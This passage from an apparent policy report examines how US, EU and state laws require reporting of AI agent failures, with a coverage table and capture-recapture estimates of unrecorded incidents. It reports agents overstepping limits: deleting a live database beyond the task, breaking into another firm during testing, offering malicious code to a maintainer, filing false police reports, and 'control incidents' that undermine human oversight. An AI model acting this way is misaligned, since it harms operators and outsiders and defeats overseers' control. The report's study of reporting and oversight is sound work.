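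Listed companies also have a duty to investors. The 2023 cyber incident rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) defines an incident as an "unauthorized occurrence" that jeopardises a company's information or systems. When the SEC adopted the rule, it explained that an accident can be unauthorised, and gave the accidental exposure of customer data as an example. So a company could not ignore an AI agent's mistake merely because no hacker was involved.

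The SEC's deadline runs from the company's decision that the incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. A company that discovers a failure on Monday 1 March 2027 and decides a week later that it is material would have to file by Friday 12 March. The company makes this decision itself, though it must do so without unreasonable delay, and immateriality is the reason companies most often give for not disclosing cyberattacks. In May 2025, banking groups asked the SEC to withdraw the rule, so companies should check the current version of Form 8-K before relying on these details.

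### The delayed rule for critical infrastructure

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but its duties do not begin until the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issues a final rule. CISA proposed one in April 2024 and missed its legal deadline of October 2025. Poireault (2026), in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*, reports that a May 2026 target also slipped and the government then aimed for September.

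CISA sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October. Mascellino reports in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) that it was still pending on 10 November, when only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA. The law firm Wiley notes in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026) that the government has not released the text under review. Details based on the 2024 draft could therefore change, especially since many commenters asked CISA to narrow it.

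The draft covers organisations in 16 sectors if they are too large to count as small businesses, plus some others regardless of size. Frank Balonis of the security company Kiteworks told Poireault that about 316,000 organisations would have to comply. They would have to keep logs, communications and other evidence about a reported incident for two years. For agent failures, this requirement could matter as much as the 72-hour deadline, because a model developer may delete its copy of a session after 30 days.

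CIRCIA also reduces some of the legal risks that discourage candid reports. Reports would be exempt from freedom of information requests, and the government could not use them as evidence in enforcement actions. Balonis points out that the protection does not cover the incident itself or answers a company gives under subpoena. A company that reported an agent's failure could still face a case based on the agent's logs.

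Companies can already report to CISA voluntarily, but its form does not suit agent failures well. The version CISA released on 9 November includes questions about malware, social engineering, hacking techniques and insider threats. A company whose own agent deleted a database by mistake might choose "insider threat" because no other option fits better, and CISA could then have trouble telling the agent's failure from an employee's sabotage.

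Government contractors may have separate duties. Defence contractors already report cyber incidents to the Department of Defense. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026) describes forthcoming rules that would give other contractors 72 hours to report breaches involving sensitive government information.

### When the agent had permission

Several US cybersecurity rules depend on whether someone acted without authority, which is hard to judge when an agent was using an account the company had given it. CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* quote the definition of an incident that applies to federal agencies, part of which covers events that jeopardise information or systems "without lawful authority". CIRCIA builds on a definition with the same phrase.

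The dental software company's agent used an administrator's account that could delete any database. A lawyer trying to avoid a report could argue that the company had authorised the account to do what it did. A regulator could reply that the engineer had authorised the agent only to clean up a test database. Both readings are reasonable, because permission settings and instructions are different kinds of authorisation.

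A 2021 Supreme Court case about a different statute, the main federal law against computer crime, gives some support to the lawyer's reading. The court held that a police officer who took money to search a licence plate database had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database for his job. A court would not have to interpret a reporting law the same way, but a company could cite the decision.

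Federal agencies would find this argument harder to make, because their definition of an incident also covers violations of security policies and acceptable use policies. If an agency's policy barred agents from live databases, a deletion could be an incident whatever the account's permissions. The definition behind CIRCIA doesn't cover such violations. This creates an incentive to keep rules for agents vague, because a company with vague rules may find it easier to argue that an agent stayed within its authority.

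The EU laws depend less on authority but, like the US ones, they cover only harm to data, computer systems and the services that run on them. An agent could pay $40,000 to the wrong supplier, send a false tip to the police, or reject qualified job applicants because of their names, all while the systems work and the records are accurate. These failures could break other laws, and a large enough loss might have to appear in a listed company's accounts. But none is clearly a breach or a cyber incident, even though the victims may be worse off than people whose bookings disappeared for a weekend.

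### Colorado's duty on deployers

Colorado's 2024 AI law, SB 24-205, covered AI systems that played a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, loans, housing and health care. A deployer that discovered its system had caused unlawful discrimination had to tell the state attorney general without unreasonable delay, and within 90 days. This duty applied whether or not anyone had broken into the system, and whether or not the agent had acted within its permissions.

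If the German retailer's hiring agent had screened applicants in Colorado, and an analyst had discovered the discrimination on 1 March, the retailer would have had 90 days, until 30 May, to report it. Under the EU AI Act, the retailer would have to tell the vendor within about a day, and the vendor would normally have 15 days to report. Colorado required the firm that saw the outcomes to report directly to the state.

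A firm that must disclose only the problems it discovers can benefit from not looking for them. Colorado's law reduced this problem by requiring many deployers to assess their systems' effects and check them for discrimination at least once a year. Developers also had to warn the attorney general and known deployers about discrimination risks within 90 days of discovering them, so companies using the same product could learn about a problem found at one of them.

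The law was also narrow in other ways, and would not have required a report about the dental company's deletion, an unauthorised payment or an agent that made equally bad decisions about everyone.

Colorado's legislature postponed the law's start date from February to June 2026 and has amended the law, so the 2024 version is no longer a reliable guide to deployers' duties. A company that uses agents for hiring or lending in Colorado should check whether the current statute still requires the 90-day report, and from what date, before building a procedure around it. The 2024 version is still a useful example of how a legislature can require deployers to report harm that cybersecurity laws don't cover.

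### What the White House has demanded

President Trump announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's term for advanced AI. The task force's leaders include the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm.

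*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the force's leaders as warning that delayed notification and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated". They addressed the warning to "all SI companies", and nothing in it suggests that they also meant firms such as dental software suppliers.

The demand appears to have no legal force of its own. A binding duty would require a statute or a regulation authorized by one, and a task force cannot create either by issuing a statement. Stan reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October. Trump has described a related agreement with AI chief executives as "morally binding". An earlier executive order was also voluntary. According to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, it invited developers to submit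 models for government testing and explicitly ruled out mandatory approval.

Developers still have reasons to take the demand seriously. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, so a developer that publicly promised to report incidents and then hid one could face a claim similar to California's against OpenAI. Another of the task force's leaders, Emil Michael, is a senior defence official, and developers that want defence contracts may not want to defy him. In the earlier cost model, the warning raises M, the cost of being exposed after staying silent, by an unknown amount.

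It is also unclear what a developer would have to disclose, or when. "Immediately" could mean within hours of noticing something strange or as soon as staff understand what happened. Michael is designing a process for laboratories to warn the government about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) and other problems. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force has 120 days to decide how the government should handle AI. If that period began on 15 October, when the task force adopted its charter, it will end on 12 February 2027. The task force has also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers that will cover "model control and accountability".

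### Control incidents and control near misses

A day after that meeting, three federal agencies published guidance that describes agent failures more precisely than any of the cybersecurity laws. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. They may also apply to deployers of such agents. The guidance defines two kinds of event:

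- In a **control incident**, one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These can be explicit or implicit, and their purpose must be to define the agent's task or to keep humans in oversight.
- A **control near miss** does not become a control incident but presents a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

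An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. If a hacker hides instructions in an email and the agent follows them, the agencies would not treat the agent's actions as the primary cause of a control incident. A control incident does not have to involve hacking or affect anyone outside the firm. The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and movements of physical machinery.

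This definition closes much of the gap in the cybersecurity laws. The agencies point out that a cybersecurity incident happens to data or computers, whereas a control incident starts with the AI system. The dental company's deletion could be a control incident even though the agent's account had permission, because the engineer had limited the task to the test database. If the engineer had named the live database by mistake, the same loss would not count, because the agent would have been following instructions.

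The hiring agent is harder to classify because it screened applicants as it was told to, but did so badly and unlawfully. Unless its operator had set a rule or control against discrimination that the agent compromised, the failure might not be a control incident. The definition is well suited to agents that exceed their task, but much less to agents that perform it harmfully.

The definition of a near miss is fairly wide because, unlike the AI Incident Database's, it does not require something outside the AI system to have prevented the harm. A laboratory that followed it could therefore count a deletion blocked by the agent's own built-in check as a near miss, and learn that the agent had tried to delete the wrong database.

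The reporting practices cover coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. Hoefer says that the guidance provides channels for reporting incidents and near misses to the three agencies, and asks firms to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what agents did and analyse the root cause. The guidance also recommends that firms give affected outsiders a way to report problems to them, which could have helped the owner of DSEwiki.

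A firm breaks no law by ignoring all ten practices, but a claimant might cite the guidance in court as evidence of what a careful developer would have done. A firm that adopts the definitions will also create records of control incidents and near misses. Like other safety records, these may be obtainable by a claimant.

Deployers have less guidance. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises the findings of a May workshop with more than 400 participants. The institute lists information sharing and clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users among the subjects for future work. The guidance leaves open whether the dental company, the agent's vendor or the model's developer should report the deletion.

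### Proposals for a federal duty

Members of Congress have proposed the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, but as of December 2026 none is law, so none requires firms to report failures. If one passes, firms will need to check whether it covers deployers as well as developers, failures without a cyber breach, and near misses.

Advocates were already debating those choices before the Hugging Face breach. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes a proposal for a national incident database from the Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit. Companies would have to report deaths, disruption to critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. They could choose whether to report near misses and operational failures, which would probably include the dental company's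 deletion.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, replied that sweeping requirements would burden developers and deployers and collect information of little use. He preferred to focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities, and warned that reports could lead to lawsuits. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society argued that a well-designed system would reduce that risk, because a company that had learned from other firms' reports and improved its safeguards could show a court that it had acted reasonably. This is plausible for a company that acts on the reports, but the same records would help someone suing a company that had read about a flaw and not fixed it.

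The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, also wants narrow mandatory reporting duties. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* recommends voluntary channels for most near misses and less serious events. The Forum warns that firms would share less with each other if telling another firm about a problem could trigger a duty to report it to the government.

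The forum's members have an obvious interest in keeping mandatory duties narrow, but the concern is reasonable, and they already have a voluntary system. Six companies have piloted an agreement, signed in March 2025, to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The forum says this has led to concrete security improvements, though it does not describe them. The agreement does not yet extend to the government or to companies that only deploy agents, so the dental software company could not use it to share information about its failure or learn from other companies' failures.

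## Which harms each regime captures

If the dental software company's clinics are in the EU, a data protection regulator could learn of the data deletion, but the incident probably wouldn't appear in any other official record. Other kinds of agent failure fall under other laws or none. The table shows which of ten failures each reporting duty covers, with voluntary disclosure for comparison.

So that each law covers as many failures as possible, we assume that every agent runs on a model large enough to fall under both the EU and the state rules, and that everyone involved does business in Europe and the United States. "Yes" means a law requires someone to report the failure. "Uncertain" means the answer depends on a disputed point or a missing fact. In the last column, "yes" means an organisation running such an agent has already made a similar failure public.

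Some of these duties have not started. The EU's duty for high-risk systems probably won't apply until December 2027, New York's starts in January 2027, and the US rule for critical infrastructure is still pending.

| Failure | EU high-risk duty (not yet binding) | EU general-purpose model duty (in force) | Three state laws (California's in force) | Privacy and security law (mostly in force) | Voluntary disclosure |
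|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent deletes a company's customer data | No: coding is not a listed purpose | Uncertain: the loss must be permanent and count as serious property damage | No: nobody is hurt and the loss is far below $1 billion | Uncertain: the GDPR applies if the loss puts people at risk, but US breach laws rarely cover deletion | Uncertain: PocketOS spoke out, but it had suppliers to blame |
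| A customer service agent emails personal records to a stranger | No: customer service is not a listed purpose | Uncertain: the leak may not count as a serious cybersecurity breach or a breach of fundamental rights law | No: nobody is hurt | Yes, if the leak puts people at risk (EU) or exposes data such as Social Security numbers (US) | Uncertain: a legally required notice may not mention the agent |
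| A shopping agent adds an unwanted $15 warranty to 40,000 orders | No: shopping is not a listed purpose | Uncertain: each loss is small, and the Act has no rule for adding them up | No: the total is far below $1 billion | No: data and systems are intact | Uncertain: OpenAI disclosed one unauthorised payment, months later |
| A hiring agent rejects applicants because of their ethnicity | Yes, from December 2027, if it affects enough people | Uncertain: the model must have contributed and its developer must find out | No: nobody is physically hurt | No: data and systems are intact | Uncertain: the firm would be admitting to illegal discrimination |
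| An agent sends a false report to the police | No: the firm did not build the agent for police work | Uncertain: it depends on what happens to anyone the report names | No: nobody is hurt | No: data and systems are intact | Yes: Anthropic |
| An agent files practice forms on a live government site | No: the agent has no listed purpose | No: no listed harm follows | No: nobody is hurt | No: the site works as designed | Yes: Anthropic |
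| An agent breaks into another firm during testing | No: the model under test has no listed purpose | Uncertain: OpenAI reported a case, but EU law may exempt testing before release | No, according to California | Uncertain: the victim must report if the intrusion exposes personal data or disrupts a covered service | Yes: OpenAI, and Hugging Face as the victim |
| An agent offers malicious code to a software project | No: the agent has no listed purpose | Uncertain: a failed attack may not count as a serious breach | No: the agent deceives a maintainer, not its developer | No, unless the project accepts the code and it damages a system | Yes: the UK AI Security Institute |
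| An agent that ranks emergency calls puts a heart attack last, and the patient suffers lasting harm | Yes, from December 2027: ranking emergency calls is a listed purpose | Yes, if the developer learns that its model contributed | Uncertain: a wrong ranking may not count as loss of control | No: data and systems are intact | Uncertain: disclosure could help the patient sue |
| An engineer stops a coding agent just before it deletes a live database | No: coding is not a listed purpose | No: a listed harm must have occurred | No, unless the agent deceived its developer and showed increased catastrophic risk | No: NIS2 only invites voluntary reports | Uncertain: the firm gains little by telling anyone |

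### Harms that several laws cover and harms that none does

The patient's injury is the only harm covered under two laws. It is easy to recognise, and the EU and state AI laws all include serious injury in their definitions. But only the EU's duty on model developers clearly covers it today, and a developer may never learn that the injury happened.

The data leak is the only other failure that a law already in force clearly covers, and it is a privacy law rather than an AI law. Discriminatory hiring will be covered from December 2027. Colorado's law on AI discrimination might cover it sooner, depending on the law's current text.

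No law in the table clearly requires anyone to report the other seven cases. None applies to the government forms or the near miss, and only the EU's duty on model developers might apply to the purchases, the police report and the malicious code. In most of these cases the agent damaged no data or computers, which rules out the security laws, and the harm was too mild for the AI laws.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that gaps like these arise because lawmakers set thresholds for harms that already have agreed definitions, which leaves harms such as manipulation and psychological damage harder to detect. They add that a developer may see a dangerous event, such as the theft of its model, without being able to see the harm that follows. A duty to report that starts only once somebody confirms harm doesn't work well for such events. Public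 health rules, by contrast, require countries to notify the World Health Organization of even a single smallpox case.

The unwanted warranties show another gap. They cost customers $600,000 in total, but no customer loses more than $15, and few people would complain to a regulator about that. Gomez and colleagues note that SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and has no rule for combining related ones. The EU AI Act refers to harm that can spread at scale but doesn't specify how firms should detect a pattern. DORA, the EU's finance law, does require firms to combine technology incidents that share a root cause. With a similar rule in the AI Act, the 40,000 small losses might count as one serious loss.

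*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) similarly argues that the Commission's draft guidance wrongly assumes that one system causes one event. One of its examples is fuel pricing in Germany, where competing algorithms reacted to each other and prices rose without any agreement between the sellers. The paper also objects that the draft gives users, researchers and civil society groups no structured way to report. This matters a lot for the warranties, because a consumer group might notice the pattern before the shop or the model's developer did.

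The EU's duty on model developers has the least clear coverage in the table. It could cover anywhere from one to eight of the ten failures, depending on how regulators resolve the uncertain cells. The coverage of the three state laws is much more certain, since nine of their ten cells are "no."

Voluntary disclosure fills some of the gaps. All four clear yeses in its column are for failures that no law clearly covers. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* similarly notes that in 2026 the public learned of agent incidents from independent researchers, AI firms, companies that agents had breached and government evaluators. But the disclosures behind the four yeses came from two large laboratories under heavy scrutiny, a public institute and a victim. None came from an ordinary company admitting that its own use of an agent went wrong, so the column gives little evidence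 of what a retailer would do.

### How much depends on who ran the agent

If an agent breaks into a company's computers and copies its customer files, the legal duty to report could differ widely depending on who ran the agent.

If a laboratory was testing an unreleased model, EU law may exempt the laboratory, and the state laws would apply only if the model had also deceived the laboratory in a way that showed increased catastrophic risk. If a retailer was using an agent built on a model already on sale, the retailer would not have to report the intrusion under these laws. The model's developer might have to report it to the EU, but only after learning of it. If the retailer's agent ran on a small open-weight model, probably nobody would have to report the intrusion under any of the AI laws in the table.

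The company that lost the files has the same duties in all three cases, because its duties under privacy law depend on whose data the intruder accessed. This makes privacy law the most consistent of these regimes, but it relies on the company noticing the intrusion.

Matias and Zhang argue that rules based on computing power cannot account for agents at all. They would instead base rules on how independently an agent acts, where a firm deploys it and which tools it can use, and they would spread reporting duties along the whole supply chain. As one example, they cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that AI models anyone can run locally could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. If someone released such a worm, there might be no frontier developer in a position to see or report it.

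The EU's high-risk duty depends more on a system's purpose than on who trained the model. From December 2027, a hiring agent that rejects people with Turkish names would be reportable. Setting retail prices is not a listed purpose, so a shopping agent that charged the same people more would not be reportable, even though the discrimination could be just as illegal. A lawmaker could defend this distinction on the grounds that being denied a job matters more than paying a slightly higher price. But researchers who used the reports to study where AI discriminates would miss the pricing cases.

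### Published mappings of real incidents

MIT's AI Incident Tracker offers the closest thing to a published count of real incidents that fall under these laws. It uses language models to classify cases from the AI Incident Database, and it places 26% of recorded incidents in the EU AI Act's high-risk category and 5% in the banned-use category. MIT publishes only percentages, but the database held 1,505 records in June 2026. If the tracker covered all of them, about 390 would be high-risk and 75 would involve a banned use.

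The 26% is best read as a rough upper limit on the share of incidents the high-risk duty could cover. A high-risk system's failure is reportable only if it causes a serious listed harm, and the tracker's count includes incidents whether or not they meet that test. The database also covers every kind of AI system, and its most common type of case involves deepfake videos, so the share for agents alone could be quite different. Only 2% of the incidents happened before a system's release, so failures like the Hugging Face breach are rare in the data, possibly because outsiders seldom hear about testing.

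Classifying a case by EU risk category is also hard. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers independently classified the same ten incidents. Their agreement on the EU category was 0.56, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Four of the eight language models MIT tested initially agreed with the experts' joint answers less often than chance would predict. After MIT clarified the instructions, the best model did as well as the human reviewers, but this test used the same ten incidents MIT had used to improve the instructions. Because experts with the same documents disagreed about the category, a firm deciding whether it must report an incident may in good faith reach a different answer from its regulator.

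Gomez and colleagues worked through ten real or adapted incidents by hand, asking whether each would trigger an alarm under eight criteria they had developed partly from existing laws. Five incidents warranted international action, two warranted a warning and three warranted neither. One of the two that warranted a warning was a security flaw that exposed a database on a platform for agents. The flaw had done little damage, but an attacker could have used it to do much more. The criteria covered it because they include near misses, unlike most of the legal definitions. Ten hand-picked cases can show that a type of gap exists, but not how often real incidents fall into it.

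The largest sample is the comparison of AI incidents with US securities filings by Allmendinger and colleagues. Besides looking for reports of particular incidents, they checked whether each company had ever warned investors about that type of risk. For 950 of the 1,901 incidents, it had not done so either before the incident or in its next filing. Coverage varied enormously with the kind of harm:

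- For 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, the company's filings mentioned the type of risk.
- For harms to society as a whole, such as disinformation, only 2% did.

The research suggests that companies mention a harm when somebody can make them pay for it. Investors care about a faulty product that leads to lawsuits, but disinformation rarely gives any one person grounds to sue. Amazon and Apple are partial exceptions, because they seldom mentioned the relevant risk even when their systems had injured workers or failed users, possibly because a single incident hardly matters to companies that large.

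Before the incident, companies had mentioned the relevant type of risk in 58% of cases where they supplied the AI system, but in only 24% of cases where they used someone else's. Differences between the companies and products in the two groups could explain some of this gap, but it fits the pattern in the AI laws, which often require the least reporting from the organisation using an agent.

These figures probably overstate how much companies disclose, because a general warning about AI errors counts as a match. They also exclude 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents the researchers collected, because those involved no company that files with the US securities regulator. OpenAI, which does not file with it, was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

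### How reporting rates distort the record

Suppose agents cause 1,000 failures in a year. Six hundred are internal data losses, like the dental company's, and firms report 2% of them. Another 100 are physical injuries, and 80% of those come to light. The remaining 300 harm outsiders in other ways, and 20% of those come to light.

| Type of failure | Actual failures | Share of all failures | Reporting rate | Recorded cases | Share of the record |
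|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal data loss | 600 | 60% | 2% | 12 | 8% |
| Harm to outsiders | 300 | 30% | 20% | 60 | 39% |
| Physical injury | 100 | 10% | 80% | 80 | 53% |
| Total | 1,000 | 100% | 15.2% | 152 | 100% |

Only one in ten agent failures injures someone, and data loss is the most common failure. Even if every entry in this record were accurate, a reader would conclude from it that most failures cause injuries and that data losses are rare.

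The mistake could lead a regulator to spend its whole budget on agents that control machinery, or an insurer to charge a software company too little for cover against data loss. The regulator's choice could still be right, because one injury may matter more than many deleted files, but the regulator should know how common each failure is before choosing.

These reporting rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI agents, but there are good reasons to expect large differences. Daniel Atherton, who edits the AI Incident Database, told TIME that journalists cover only some incidents and that not all of those reach the database. These losses compound, so if journalists covered a tenth of one type of failure and the database picked up half of their stories, it would contain only 5% of those failures.

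Incident reporting captures sudden, shocking events more easily than gradual ones. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, warns that incident records favour acute, legally visible harms. When a child slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot, there may never be an event that anyone could report. Similarly, an agent that makes small mistakes in thousands of invoices is less likely to appear in an incident database than one that deletes everything in nine seconds.

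Legal duties can add their own distortions. If the laws in the table worked perfectly, official records would contain many data leaks and, from 2028, many cases of biased hiring, but hardly any false police reports. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, recommends that governments begin by collecting AI security incidents, because they already have institutions for that and the politics are easier (McGregor 2026, in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*). This is sensible for a government that would otherwise collect nothing, but it would fill the first official records with intrusions and leaks, which readers could easily mistake for the main harms agents cause.

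Comparing countries by the number of reports they receive would be misleading. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that most reporting provisions name a body to report to but leave the trigger, the deadline or both undefined. A country with few reports may therefore have safe agents, a vague law or firms that interpret the law narrowly.

### Recording how each case came to light

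The easiest remedy is to record how each failure became known. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) does this for 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents and similar systems. It also records whether each event harmed a real person or organisation or only demonstrated that harm was possible.

| How the event came to light | Records | Caused real harm |
|---|---|---|
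| Someone observed a real attack or attempted attack | 110 | 92 (84%) |
| The system failed without an attacker | 92 | 87 (95%) |
| A security researcher or company disclosed a flaw | 199 | 2 (1%) |
| Researchers demonstrated a problem | 86 | 3 (3%) |

Overall, 38% of the events caused real harm, but that share could change without agents becoming more or less dangerous. For example, if security researchers published another 200 flaws next year and nothing else changed, it would drop to about 27%. The largest source of records was one security researcher's website. Among the 336 cases in which a generative AI agent had itself acted, excluding that website raised the share that caused real harm from 24% to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raised it to 40%.

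The same information can stop readers from wrongly concluding from these records that autonomy is dangerous. Among those 336 cases, 54% of those involving fully autonomous agents caused real harm, compared with 8% of those involving simple assistants. But most of the records about assistants came from researchers reporting flaws, while many of those about autonomous agents came from real accidents and attacks. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the whole registry so that each group had the same mix of sources, the figures were 45% and 42%. Autonomous agents may well be more dangerous, but these records cannot establish it.

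Splitting cases by source doesn't show how many failures are missing. It also depends on classifying each case correctly, and here one curator assigned the labels and a second person checked them after seeing the curator's answers. The researchers' employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest that they disclose. Still, adding a field for how each story began would take little work for a database that already collects news articles.

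### Noting when a threshold changed

A record can also change when reporting rules change. In the example of 1,000 failures, suppose that a new law raises the reporting rate for harm to outsiders from 20% to 60%. If the same failures happen the next year, the record grows from 152 cases to 272. Recorded harm to outsiders triples, and the share of injuries falls from 53% to 29%. A newspaper could report a wave of agents harming the public, and a developer could boast that injuries had become a smaller part of the problem, even though only the reporting rate had changed.

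Something similar seems to have happened in securities filings. Allmendinger and colleagues found that the share of incidents involving a type of risk the company never mentioned fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Companies began to mention many kinds of AI risk at around the same time, after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Several new rules also appeared during the period, and the researchers could not separate their effects. They also cite earlier cybersecurity research that found companies' warnings to investors predicted later breaches less well after regulators issued guidance in 2011. Companies had started to include the warnings whether or not they faced much risk.

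Anyone who keeps incident data can mark the dates when reporting duties start, which for AI agents include 1 January 2027 in New York and 2 December 2027 in the EU. Reports of discriminatory hiring will probably jump in 2028, after the EU duty starts, even if hiring agents become fairer. A better method is to record whether each new case would also have met the old threshold, which gives readers one consistent series across the change. This works only if reports contain enough detail to apply the old test. It also assumes that firms didn't become more willing to report at the same time, as they might after a well-publicised new law.

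Changes in how editors search can have the same effect as changes in the law. The AI Incident Database (2026) reports that its editor ran concentrated searches of news from the Balkans and southeastern Europe to find incidents the database had missed. The searches make the record more complete, but a chart of incidents by region would show a sudden increase there. Recent months also appear to have had fewer incidents than they did, because some are added late. In March 2026, a Meta agent's advice allegedly exposed sensitive data to employees, but the database did not add the case until May at the earliest.

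### Comparing independent sources

An analyst who knew the true reporting rates could estimate total harms by dividing the recorded incidents by those rates. The 12 recorded data losses at a 2% reporting rate imply 600 in total, and the 80 recorded injuries at 80% imply 100. Small errors in the assumed rate matter most where reporting is rarest. If the analyst assumed that firms reported 4% of data losses instead of 2%, the estimate would fall from 600 to 300. The same two-point error for injuries, 82% instead of 80%, would lower the estimate only from 100 to about 98.

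One way to estimate the reporting rate is to compare two lists of failures compiled independently. Suppose the dental software company finds 40 failures in its agents' logs, and its support desk has complaints about 15. If 10 failures appear on both lists, customers complained about a quarter of the failures in the logs. The company could then guess that complaints reveal about a quarter of all its agents' failures.

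The estimate is reliable only if the two lists are independent. If engineers mainly reviewed the logs of sessions that customers had complained about, the overlap would be too large, and the company would overestimate how much complaints reveal. Public databases have this problem on a larger scale because most of them rely on the same news coverage, so two of them may contain the same case only because their editors read the same article.

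Definitions of an incident also differ. The OECD's definition of an AI incident, which Ezell and colleagues quote, includes harm to property even if the harm is not serious. The unwanted warranties could therefore count as an incident under that definition but not as a serious incident under the EU AI Act. Their absence from a regulator's list would not be evidence that anyone had failed to report them.

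### Estimating missing cases from overlap

Statisticians use the overlap between two lists to estimate how many cases appear on neither, a method called capture-recapture. If one list has *a* cases, another has *b*, and *m* appear on both, the estimated total is *a* × *b* ÷ *m*. The reasoning is that the second list probably contains about the same fraction of all cases as it does of the first list's cases. For the dental software company, the estimate is 40 × 15 ÷ 10, or 60 failures. The two lists contain 45 different failures, so about 15 would be missing from both.

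*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) searched the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Incident Database for incidents with "agent" in the title and found 20 in the first and 16 in the second, with six in both. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap gives an estimated total of about 53 incidents. The databases hold 30 different incidents between them, so they would be missing about 23.

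Their wider search gives a very different estimate. It retrieved 979 records, and the researchers removed 29 duplicates, leaving 950. With an overlap of 29, the formula gives a total of between 7,100 and 7,500, depending on which database's copy they removed. The gap may be due to missed duplicates, which are hard to find by title and description because two editors may describe the same event in different words. If the researchers had missed another 100, the estimate would fall to about 1,650. Wang and colleagues do not make these estimates, and instead use the small overlap to argue for searching both databases, which is a safer use of it.

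The method also assumes that every case is equally likely to appear on a list. Suppose that two independent databases each record the 1,000 failures at the rates in the earlier example. Each would hold about 152 cases, and about 76 would appear in both, because injuries tend to reach both. The formula would then give a total of about 300, less than a third of the true number, making both databases look far more complete than they are.

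Estimating each type of failure separately solves this in principle. For injuries, 80 × 80 ÷ 64 gives 100, and for harm to outsiders, 60 × 60 ÷ 12 gives 300. But each database would hold only about 12 of the 600 data losses, the type the record misses most, and there is nearly a four in five chance that the databases would have none of these in common. The formula would then require dividing by zero, so it would give no estimate.

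More elaborate versions of the method can account for some of these problems. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) estimated that existing records included 53–72% of fatal incidents but 62–81% of deaths, which suggests that larger incidents were more likely to be recorded. Its model allows for conditions that affect several sources at once, such as weather or an incident's severity, though some dependence between sources may remain. According to the study, the overlap will also look too small if a database lists only the first few sources for each event.

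That warning applies to the OECD's monitor, which attaches new articles to an event for only four days. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that later coverage can make the monitor count one incident several times. It argues that the count is still a reasonable lower bound for most harms, because so many incidents go unreported. This is probably true of the overall total, but may not be true of a famous case that newspapers covered for months.

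Any estimate based on the overlap between public databases covers only failures that could have appeared in them. It leaves out, for example, a deletion that a company fixed overnight and kept to itself. Kumar and colleagues found 115 duplicates among the 602 candidate records they collected, and they warn that such duplicates cannot be used to infer how many events nobody disclosed.

Random sampling can estimate how many incidents a search missed without assuming that two sources are independent. It requires only a fair sample and consistent judgement about what qualifies. Wang and colleagues found 695 qualifying incidents, then checked a random sample of 280 of the 2,775 records that their search had passed over. Twenty-three of those also qualified. If the same proportion held for all 2,775, the search missed about 228 incidents and found roughly three-quarters of the total. This estimate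 still covers only incidents that had already reached one of the two databases. Finding a deletion that a company fixed overnight would require sampling the company's own logs.

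## Getting early and complete reports

Regulators rarely get to search a company's logs, so they depend on what the company tells them. A company can obey a legal duty to report and still leave out the most important fact. Airlines, carmakers, hospitals and companies that lose personal data have been reporting failures for longer than AI companies, and their experience gives some idea of which rules encourage candour.

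### Aviation: reporting to an agency that cannot punish

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

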